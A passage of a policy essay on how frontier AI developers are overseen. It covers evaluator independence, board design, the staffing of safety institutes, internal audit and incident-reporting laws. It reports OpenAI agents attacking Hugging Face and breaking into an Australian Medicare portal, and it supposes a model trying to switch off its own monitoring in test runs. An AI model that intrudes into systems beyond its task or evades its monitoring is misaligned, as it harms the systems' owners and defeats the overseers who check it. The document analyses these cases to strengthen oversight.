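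A narrow scope can limit an evaluation as much as editing does. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Evaluators may also soften a report without the company ordering them to. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, edited their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, changing its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They told readers that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. According to Reuters, they also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

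That disclosure is to their credit, and it shows why refusing money isn't enough to make an evaluator independent. METR still needed OpenAI's permission to return, even though it didn't need OpenAI's fee. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure, because a developer could not keep evaluators out for writing a harsh report.

Until such a law exists, the contract can set a procedure for disagreements:

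- The developer gets a fixed period, such as ten working days, to correct errors and mark confidential passages.
- The evaluator decides on everything else, including the conclusions and the tone.
- An independent lawyer or retired judge settles disputes about what is confidential.
- The public version shows where each redaction is, and the internal safety board and any regulator receive the full text.

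The last step matters most for an internal safety board, because the board has to rule on the findings. If it reads only a version that managers have edited, those managers have considerable control over its decision, even if the board members' positions are secure.

### When a stricter board hears less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, presents an argument against independent boards. A company's board both advises the chief executive and monitors her. If she tells the directors more, they can advise her better, but they also learn enough to interfere with plans she prefers. An independent board is more likely to interfere, so she tells it less. In their model, shareholders can therefore do better with a board that is friendly to management.

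Suppose the board's advice on a safety problem is worth $2 million to the chief executive, and the board's intervention would cost her $10 million. She will tell the board about the problem only if she thinks the chance that it will intervene is below 20%.

Suppose she knows of 100 problems. She tells a mild board about all 100, and it intervenes in 15% of them, so it acts on 15. She tells a strict board, which would intervene in 60% of cases, about none. If the strict board discovers 10 by other means, it acts on 6, so it fixes fewer problems than the mild board even though its members are braver.

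Their paper is theoretical, but some evidence fits it. In *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (2011), Olubunmi Faleye, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash studied American companies where most independent directors sat on several monitoring committees. These boards were better at holding chief executives to account for poor performance, but their companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less. Executives may have told these boards less, or the directors may have had less time to give advice.

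Adams and Ferreira also considered companies with two boards, as in Germany, where a supervisory board oversees a separate management board. When one group advises and another monitors, the chief executive can ask for advice without informing the people who might stop her. A more independent monitor is then less likely to deprive her of good advice. An AI developer could likewise have a panel of advisers discuss early plans in confidence, while its internal safety board rules on releases.

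This separation solves the problem only if the safety board can learn about hazards without the chief executive's help. Otherwise she can tell the advisers about hazards without telling the board. In the example, if internal auditors and embedded evaluators found 50 problems for the strict board, it would act on 30 instead of 6. A founder who can't secure such sources may do better with a milder board, at least at first.

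The advisers also must not tell the safety board what they hear, or the chief executive will treat both groups as monitors. This confidentiality becomes hard to defend if the advisers learn that a model could cause a disaster. The charter should state from the start that they must report an immediate risk of severe harm. Some executives will then keep quiet about the worst risks, which is another reason for the board to have its own sources.

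Anthropic's Trust combines the two roles, so the company's leaders have a reason to tell the trustees less about their most controversial plans. A legal duty to give the trustees particular facts would reduce this problem, but it couldn't make anyone share private doubts voluntarily.

OpenAI's agreements separate the roles more clearly, perhaps by accident. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training, while Apollo will publish reports on whether models could work against their developer's intentions. Goodfire can do useful work under friendly terms, as long as OpenAI doesn't count it as one of the independent auditors that the White House accord requires.

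## Staffing, budget and stable leadership

An oversight body can have secure members and honest evaluators and still misunderstand what they find. Understanding, the third step of the oversight chain, depends heavily on the body's own resources. The body needs staff skilled enough that the developer would hire them, computers to run tests on, and leaders who stay long enough to learn how the developer operates.

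### What it takes to understand a frontier model

Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test AI agents, says in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that older tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can do that and still make a huge mistake along the way, which a tester will see only by looking at every step.

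If a body runs 1,000 tests and a specialist needs twenty minutes to read the record of each one, looking at every step will take her about 333 hours, or nine weeks. Another AI model could read the records first, but the body would have to pay for the computing and would still need someone who can tell when that model has missed something.

If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including pension and office space, a small budget of $10 million pays for 33 specialists and no computing. If half the money goes to computing, the rest pays for 16 specialists, who may have to cover half a dozen developers.

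Staff also need time to learn the job. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress in July 2026 that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", because they could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he also thought this would take more money. A newcomer who needs six months to become useful spends a quarter of a two-year tour learning, but only an eighth of a four-year one.

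### The American, British and European bodies compared

In 2026 the US testing institute, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in July, puts it at about $15 million, because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, and the British government's own figure for 2025–26, £66 million, is within that range.

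| | US institute | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan (2026) | £66 million (2025–26) | Comes from the Commission's wider budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number (July 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | More than 140 planned (2024), including non-technical staff |
| Pay | Ordinary federal pay stops just below $200,000 | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 in technical jobs (2025) | Fixed Commission grades |
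| Leadership | Two directors gone since April 2026, and an acting one since July | An interim director took over in September 2025 | A career official in the Commission |

The top British salary is worth a little over $190,000, close to the US limit, so pay alone probably doesn't explain why the British institute is so much bigger. It can afford more people at similar salaries and use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. The US institute does, though, have to compete for staff with Silicon Valley, where the same salary is less attractive than in London.

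The extra resources seem to produce results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American one. The companies choose what to list, and the US institute may have reported vulnerabilities privately. Still, unlike headcount, these listings give some measure of work done.

The EU AI Office's headcount is especially hard to interpret. The Commission's 2024 plan for more than 140 staff included lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Only one of the Office's five original units dealt with AI safety, while others did work such as supporting research and promoting the use of AI. The Office could meet its staffing target and still have few people who can test a frontier model. It needs these people more than either institute does, because it has to defend its findings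 when it fines a developer or takes a model off the market.

Authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of the AI Act's other rules, such as those for AI in recruitment. The Act requires these authorities to have enough money and enough permanently available staff with a deep understanding of AI, and governments must report on those resources every two years. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. Spain created a new AI agency, while Germany planned to give most of the work to its telecoms regulator. An existing regulator has offices and inspectors, but those inspectors may know very little about AI.

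A list of countries that have named an authority doesn't show how many of those authorities could investigate a complaint. Their ability to investigate matters less for frontier developers, because the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. But people harmed by a product built on one of those models may go to their national authority first, and the Office will learn less if nobody at that authority understands the complaint.

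### The US institute's lost directors and unpublished reports

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the US institute's director. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the institute still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent agency was doing the job in addition to his own.

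In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on a report in The Information, said that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

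Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. The Associated Press reports no case of this, but outsiders couldn't detect one while the institute publishes nothing. An informal arrangement is also harder to check than a formal transfer, because there may be no order for Congress to read.

Others argue, reasonably, that being closer to the president could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. The institute had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models only days before the administration imposed export controls on both, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision. Senior advisers and business leaders were competing for the president's attention, and the institute's experts were not among them. A White House official also told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department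 was a reason for the move.

The British institute does useful work even though one of its leaders, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. But developers publish some of its findings, so if ministers ignore one, outsiders can ask why. The US institute moved closer to the White House after losing its right to publish. A founder who is offered closer ties to government in exchange for that right should insist on keeping it.

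Congress gave the institute $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June would write the institute into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the institute, so at least one of the companies it tests does not seem to want it weak.

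### The offshore-drilling bureau and its reorganisations

A new overseer can have strong powers, a clear mission and public support, and still spend years getting its staff to work together. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. A single agency in the Department of the Interior had been promoting offshore drilling, collecting revenue from it and policing its safety. The department split up that agency, and in October 2011 the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over the safety work.

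The bureau's inspectors can shut down an entire rig, a power that no AI overseer has used on a frontier developer. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the bureau badly prepared to use its powers. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) reports that the bureau's investigators were still following procedures from before the disaster. The bureau also had no criteria for when to warn a company and when to fine it, so inspectors acted inconsistently.

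Reorganisation contributed to the bureau's problems. In 2011 the bureau had its regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, so that regional managers could not put drilling ahead of the environment. In 2013 it began another restructuring, and in February 2015 it put those staff back under the regional directors. GAO could find no clear reason in the bureau's plans for this change.

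The restructuring also delayed attempts to measure the bureau's performance. In January 2015 the bureau cancelled a contract to develop performance measures because it wanted to finish reorganising first. The same month, the department's inspector general suspended a review of the bureau's investigations for a similar reason. If a body reorganises every two or three years, there may never be a good time to evaluate it.

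Staff may also leave. When another Interior bureau announced in 2019 that its headquarters would move from Washington to Colorado, many of the headquarters staff resigned and vacancies rose by about 169%, according to GAO's *Federal Oil and Gas* (2025). Some members of Congress want to move the US AI institute to another department, and they should first ask how many of its specialists would go with it.

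### How the bureau's leaders left out their own inspectors

The offshore bureau's worst failure was its handling of a sensible idea, to inspect the riskiest platforms more closely. Staff in the Gulf of Mexico had tried this in 2009, and regional managers recommended adopting their method immediately. In 2012 the bureau's new leaders started over and hired Argonne National Laboratory to build a model that ranked platforms by five factors, including whether a platform had recently had an accident.

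GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* reports that, according to regional staff, headquarters did not tell them about the model or ask for their views before the first trial. They could have pointed out that the model ignored bankruptcies and changes of ownership, when operators tend to spend less on maintenance. Three of the first five platforms chosen for the trial were not producing oil or gas. Inspectors on the first visit did not know what their jobs were, and officials who took part called it a failure.

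The second visit went better, after headquarters asked regional staff to write the plan. But it took 500 to 600 hours of work, compared with about 100 for an ordinary annual inspection of a deep-water platform. In July 2016 the bureau adopted a proposal from regional staff to bring back "blitz" inspections, which the old agency had used before the disaster. Inspectors would visit about fifty platforms for two or three hours each and check only risky parts, such as cranes and compressors.

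Much of this account comes from regional staff, who had an interest in blaming headquarters. Headquarters said it had included them but gave GAO no evidence that it did so early in the model's development. The department's lawyers also decided that one of the regional staff's earlier ideas, checking a sample of components, did not satisfy the law, which requires a full inspection every year.

*Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight*, Rusco's (2017) testimony to Congress, reports that officials across the bureau described a "deficit of trust" caused by poor communication between headquarters and the regions. The officials added that headquarters was new, so few people there already knew the regional staff. This supports the claim that a new body struggles without existing relationships, although here the missing relationships were inside the overseer. But leaving experienced people out of a project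 could have caused both the distrust and the failed trial, so we can't tell from this case how much damage the distrust did by itself.

The same thing can happen in an AI oversight body. Suppose a tester knows that a developer's safety results always look better just before a launch. If the body's leaders hire consultants to design its review process and never talk to her, they won't learn this, however open the developer is.

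In 2016, as part of its first attempts to repair trust, the bureau asked employees whether they preferred to receive information at meetings, by email or on its website. These attempts did not address the fear among some regional staff that managers could use the misconduct investigation office to retaliate against them. The rules did not make clear which cases that office should pass to the inspector general, and in practice it often reported to someone other than the person named on the organisation chart.

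### What improved at the bureau, and what may undo it

GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) made four recommendations, and GAO's later updates show that the department had carried out all four by February 2021. The bureau clarified how staff should report misconduct, set up an employee council and appointed an ombudsman to hear complaints. Abbeville Now's *GAO report cites Angelle for progress during his leadership at Bureau* quotes GAO as finding in March 2021 that the bureau had led more than 180 reform actions. GAO then took the restructuring of offshore oversight off its list of high-risk government programmes.

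More stable leadership may have helped. Scott Angelle ran the bureau from May 2017 to January 2021. He was its fourth director, and the first three had lasted less than two years each on average. GAO's criticisms also gave him a list of tasks and made it harder for the bureau to drop them halfway.

Some of his staff saw the period very differently. Richards and Doyle (2020), in *Offshore Drilling*, reported that current and former employees called the bureau demoralised and distrustful of its leaders. One employee of seven years said they had "never seen anything this broken". Unhappy people are more likely to talk to reporters, so these accounts don't show what most employees thought. But GAO closed its recommendations largely because the bureau had documented new processes, and employees can be too afraid to use a process that exists on paper, such as going to an ombudsman. A staff survey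 repeated over those years, with results for each region, would have been better evidence than either.

GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* reports that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for closure or removal in June 2023, and it calls for better enforcement. So the bureau had improved enough to come off one list but was still failing to get companies to clean up on time.

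In April 2026 the department announced that it would merge the bureau with the agency that leases areas for drilling, undoing much of the separation made after the disaster. Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior Department to merge offshore oil and gas regulatory agencies* (2026) reports that the offshore industry welcomed the plan as a way to fix delays and inconsistency. Environmental groups said it would remove checks and balances.

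The bureau is short of staff as it faces the merger. E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that the bureau's top safety regulator in Alaska described his office's staffing as "below sustainable levels". Any working relationships the bureau has built since 2017 will have to survive another reorganisation with fewer staff.

### How American agencies earned their autonomy

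Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers the best-known account of how some agencies become hard for politicians to control. His book *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) covers three US departments from 1862 to 1928. He calls an agency autonomous when it acts on its own goals and politicians let it, even though they would have preferred something else.

Carpenter argues that a statute alone rarely produces this. An agency first needs its own goals and the ability to achieve them. It then needs a reputation, among people from different parties and industries, for doing something valuable that nobody else can do. Politicians who attack such an agency annoy many different groups.

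Harvey Wiley, for example, was chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture for almost thirty years. He fed common food preservatives to volunteers to see whether they fell ill, publicised the results, and built alliances with women's clubs, doctors and some food companies. When Congress passed a food and drug law in 1906, it gave much of the enforcement to his bureau. The Post Office also gained autonomy in this period, but the Department of the Interior largely did not.

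Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), makes a similar argument about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 1962, but Carpenter shows that its scientists had already developed many of the practices the new law made official. This suggests that an AI body should do a narrow job very well before asking for broad power.

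The theory has limits. Reputation's effects are easier to see in agencies that became famous than in competent ones that politicians closed. An agency that protects its reputation may also avoid mistakes that make the news but tolerate those that don't, such as delaying a useful drug. And farmers could easily see that the Post Office had started delivering to their homes, whereas few people will notice when an AI institute prevents an accident.

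The US AI institute fits Carpenter's argument fairly well. It has a reputation in Washington for technical talent, but so few people outside a small group of specialists would miss it that the White House could remove its director without political damage. A ban on publishing hides the institute's findings and also stops it from earning the reputation that could protect it.

### Hiring from the companies

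The quickest way to get people who understand frontier models is to hire them from frontier developers. These hires know which logs to ask for and which reassuring answers mean little. A body that refused to hire them would depend more on the developer's own explanations, and could also come to see things as the developer does that way.

Hiring from industry also brings a risk of capture, although in the Australian nursing homes much of that risk came from inspectors who hoped for industry jobs later. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that an inspector at the old offshore agency had visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company.

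Kratsios' tours of duty create a conflict of interest. Someone who joins a testing institute for two years will spend part of that time thinking about where to work next, and the companies she is testing pay best for her skills. Longer appointments and a career path inside the institute would reduce the temptation to go easy on those companies, but they cost more and may put off the people Kratsios wants.

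Paul Christiano's career shows a benefit and a drawback of experts moving between government and AI companies. He led alignment work at OpenAI and later became head of AI safety at the US institute, a job Transformer still listed him as holding in July. In September he joined OpenAI's safety committee. The committee gained someone who knows how the government tests models, and nothing about the move suggests that he had favoured the company while at the institute. But he could hardly keep testing OpenAI's models for the government, so a very small institute lost one of its best-known experts to a company it oversees.

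A founder can manage the risk without banning such moves. New staff could sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions about their former employer for two years. Staff who leave could wait a year before joining any developer whose models they had examined, and the body could pay them for part of that year. Paying half of a $200,000 salary to ten departing staff a year would cost $1 million. The British institute could probably afford that, but the same amount would be a tenth of what Congress gives the American one.

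## Getting accurate information from inside the developer

Skilled overseers can still misjudge a model if the company gives them a poor account of it. Suppose a researcher finds that a new model tried to switch off its own monitoring in 3 of 200 test runs. She tells her team leader, and the news passes through the head of safety and senior executives to the internal safety board. A regulator usually hears last, in a letter that the company's lawyers have already read.

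### Where a finding can go missing

A finding can wait at each handover on its way to the board. If the team leader reviews results weekly, executives review risks monthly and the board committee meets quarterly, a finding that just misses each meeting takes about 128 days to reach the directors, and an average one takes about 64. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so the directors may be discussing a model that is already on sale.

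The finding can also sound less serious each time someone summarizes it. The team leader, who has seen many odd results, writes "rare monitoring anomalies". The head of safety, who has two pages to cover twelve topics, writes "no findings that should block release". Each summary is defensible, but a director who reads only the last one doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

The researcher may also drop the finding herself. She suspects a fault in the test, repeats it 50 times and doesn't see the behavior again. If the model behaves this way in 1.5% of runs, the chance of 50 clean runs is 0.985⁵⁰, or about 47%, so she has learned very little from the repeat. She could still easily accept it if she is under pressure to ship.

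A founder can prevent some of this with little effort. The charter can require that any finding above a set severity reach the committee's chair within three days, with the researcher's own text and numbers attached. It can also let the chair call the researcher without asking her manager. But someone still has to grade the severity, and a manager with a launch next week has a reason to grade it just below the threshold. So the board needs someone to check whether the rule works.

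### The three lines of defence

Banks and most listed companies divide this work using the three lines of defence, also called the Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who run operations, which at an AI developer means the researchers and engineers who train and release models. They remain responsible for the risks they create. The second line is specialists, such as safety, security and compliance teams, who help the first line manage those risks and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of daily operations and reports to the board.

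Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. In the monitoring example, the risk officer would report on the model, and the auditor would tell the board that this report omitted three worrying runs.

Schuett mainly argues that directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. At AI developers, the people who test a model during training are often the people building it. In their safety frameworks, the companies also promise to pause when safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities, but a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the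 company is keeping its promise or only completing the formalities.

He also suggests that internal audit could receive complaints from staff. An engineer may trust auditors more than a unit that answers to management, and she can show them secrets she could not give to a journalist. Auditors don't normally do this job, though, and she would need to believe they would keep her name from the executives.

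Schuett says it is hard to tell whether any of this would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they felt that the chief executive was misleading them. An audit unit would at least have given the directors their own source of information inside the company.

### Objections to internal audit at AI developers

One objection to auditing is that it can delay a release. If an auditor finds a flaw in a risk assessment, the company may have to repeat the assessment, which Schuett thinks could have held up GPT-4 for weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, since a rushed release can be expensive. Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. However, a company racing a competitor may consider only the lost time.

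Another problem is that hardly anyone knows both auditing and frontier AI. An auditor hired from a bank may confirm that the safety team filled in every form without noticing that the tests were too easy. Developers could train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and Schuett recommends doing both.

His most serious warning is that senior management can capture internal audit. Even when auditors formally report straight to the board, managers find informal ways to influence them. For example, a finance director may control the unit's budget, or the head of audit may hope to become an executive. An executive may politely ask for a "more balanced" summary. A captured audit unit would be an expensive form of symbolic compliance, and it is worse than having none if it makes directors stop asking questions.

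As a remedy, Schuett proposes adding external auditors and eventually regulation. Outside evaluators also have reasons to please the developer, as the terms of their access and payment show, so adding them doesn't guarantee honesty. But management then has to influence two groups with different careers and paymasters, and a disagreement between their reports can alert the board to a possible problem. However, a board that receives too many uncoordinated reports can suffer from what auditors call "assurance fatigue" and miss the important one.

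The evidence from other industries mostly favours internal audit, but only weakly shows that it causes better outcomes. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. These links may exist because well-managed companies spend more on auditors.

Gomez and colleagues compare three things auditors could examine. Auditing a model's behaviour gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts and goes out of date quickly as models and methods of attack change. Audits of surrounding systems, such as access controls and logs, stay useful for longer. Audits of governance, meaning who can overrule whom and how concerns are escalated, are the cheapest and stay useful the longest. The researchers think a combination is the most robust.

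A founder with little money could reasonably start with a governance audit. The auditor might choose ten serious results from the original test records and trace each one up through the developer, noting when it reached the committee and whether its numbers were still included. She would need incident records, internal reports and interviews, because an organisation chart shows only that a reporting route exists.

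She would also need to work faster than most auditors. With a major release every 110 days, a yearly audit covers about three releases, and its advice on the first two comes too late. Gomez and colleagues discuss shorter cycles and continuous auditing, which cost more and interrupt the engineers more often.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are already supposed to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate, but they can decide whether to give that role to internal audit. The White House accord does call for an internal checking team, but does not specify who sets the team's pay.

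### What US banks' risk officers reveal about status

Management can ignore the second line as well as capture the third, so it matters whether a company's risk staff have any standing. The best evidence on this comes from banks before and during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the finance researchers Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli used annual reports and other public filings to score large US bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. Their index combined six measures:

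- whether the company had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether she was among the five best-paid executives;
- how her pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

The index therefore measures status better than it measures reporting lines. An earlier draft also scored whether the managers' main risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive, which is closer to what the founder of an AI oversight body wants to know.

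Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during it, and their shares lost less on the worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with smaller extreme losses in the next.

A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be what reduced the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time. Only changes in a bank's score count in this comparison, so a bank that was always cautious can't produce a false result. They also used the previous year's score to predict risk, and a statistical method that allows for past risk-taking to affect later choices about risk management.

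These steps don't rule out every other explanation. A nervous new chief executive might promote the risk officer in March and start selling risky assets in June. The bank's score would rise and its losses would fall, but the chief executive would have caused both. So the study makes it likely that powerful risk officers help, but it doesn't establish how much.

A founder could ask the same questions about an AI developer: whether the head of safety is an executive officer, how her pay compares with that of the head of product, and whether anyone on the internal safety board understands how the company trains its models. The answers are easy to collect, but also easy to fake once companies know that someone is checking, because a title and a pay rise cost little. Bank shareholders also lost money when loans failed, whereas an AI accident may mostly hurt people outside the company. That gives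 an AI company less reason to listen to even a very senior risk officer.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

After something goes wrong, a company can let outsiders investigate directly. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research do this after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

METR and Redwood were open about OpenAI's redactions and their own worry over future invitations, but readers also need to know how they got their evidence. A complete set of logs is much better evidence than a selection the company made. An employee interview may be of little use if a manager is in the room.

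A founder who negotiates such an inquiry should therefore require the report to list the records the investigators read in full, the records they saw only in part, the staff they questioned alone, and any request the company refused. The list need not reveal what the records contain, so the company can keep its secrets. The investigators need permission to ask about managers as well as models. Much of the public account of the warnings before the attack comes from OpenAI's disclosures and from employees who talked to reporters.

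OpenAI dismissed its technical contact for this inquiry in October, so it may be harder to find an employee to take that role in the next one. Anyone who does should have written rules, agreed before the inquiry starts, on what they may say and through which channels.

### Ninety-two days from the Medicare portal to the prime minister's office

The Australian case shows what happens to a finding after the company decides to tell a government. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister released on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time, so the break-in is dated 19 June, although it was still 18 June in California.

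| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August and may have found it somewhat earlier. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company was reviewing its models' past behaviour because of the Hugging Face attack. The review covered billions of runs. OpenAI might never have looked for the June intrusion if the July attack had not embarrassed it.

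OpenAI explained the next gap by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is sensible, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and the details later. The portal stayed online until 15 September, and other intruders could have used the same weakness. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

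The email then went to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia first saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily check. They began assessing it that afternoon, a Friday, and started checking on Monday whether the weakness was real. On Tuesday they confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency. The Australian AI Safety Institute, the body with the most relevant expertise, heard about it on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office asked whether anyone had contacted the institute.

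The message also became more reassuring as it was passed on. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, but disclosed that it had read parts of internal program files and settings. The note that later went to the minister said more broadly that there was no evidence that anyone had accessed "credentials or data". The writer may have meant only patients' data, but a minister reading the note quickly would still have got a milder picture than the email gave.

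Something similar may have happened with the agent's visits to other sites. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and had reached only public information. The documents released in November describe the agent first trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles could have been right about what the agent obtained, but an overseer would also want to know about the failed attempt.

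Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. The security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to fix the portal before attackers read about it. But if a company and a government agency can agree to stay silent, the public has to learn about the incident from someone else. The founder of an oversight body should have incident reports sent to more than one recipient, and set a publication date that either side can postpone only by stating a reason.

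### What Australia's rapid review recommended

The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. The ones that bear most on information are these:

- consider a compulsory deadline for companies to report AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and attacks by agents;
- explore protections for people and companies that report incidents and near misses;
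- consider criminal penalties for extreme breaches of the rules, and a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct;
- have the AI Safety Institute consider what capacity it needs for research and testing.

Other recommendations concern the government's own weaknesses, such as AI training for staff and the number of systems that anyone can reach from the internet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations do not themselves create a duty to report. At the parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notifying the government was still voluntary and said they would welcome a law, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

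Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the review's findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the reviewers looked at the nine days the warning spent inside the government.

The proposals on protection and punishment are in tension. Piper Alderman explains that "limited use" protections would restrict how authorities could use voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement against the company. Aviation offers some similar protection to people who report their own mistakes. If a first report could become evidence in a criminal case, the company's lawyers would want to spend weeks checking it before anyone sent it. Australia could protect what a company reports promptly and still punish it for hiding an incident. So far, the government has only agreed to explore such protections, and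 its announcement of the new safety duties does not mention them.

A deadline would also have removed only part of the delay. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the break-in, so a reporting duty needs to be paired with a duty to look for incidents, such as a requirement to search the records of high-risk test runs within a week.

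### Duties to report incidents in the EU, California and New York

Three jurisdictions have passed reporting laws that cover frontier developers, though New York's has not yet taken effect.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act |
| Starts | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
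| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the voluntary code | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

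The EU duty to report incidents applies to the most capable general-purpose models. It covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's list is narrower. It includes the theft or loss of control of a model only if this causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

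The Medicare break-in would probably fall outside both laws. Nobody was hurt, and the agent took aggregate statistics and internal file names. Someone could argue that the agent's behaviour showed a higher risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agent had got past a poorly secured website without deceiving the company. Neither law was written to make an American developer warn an Australian agency about a minor intrusion, though such reports might help overseers learn that a more serious intrusion is coming.

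The researcher's 3 runs out of 200 would probably not count either, because they happened in a test and harmed nobody. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Each developer writes its own summaries, so they can understate the risks as much as the ones it gives its directors.

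How long companies can delay a report also depends on when the clock starts. A company that spends a month "determining" whether it had an incident could meet New York's 72-hour deadline and miss California's 15-day deadline, even though New York's sounds much stricter. A regulator should start the clock when an employee first has good reason to suspect an incident, and allow the company to correct its first report without penalty.

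### Protection for employees who go to the authorities

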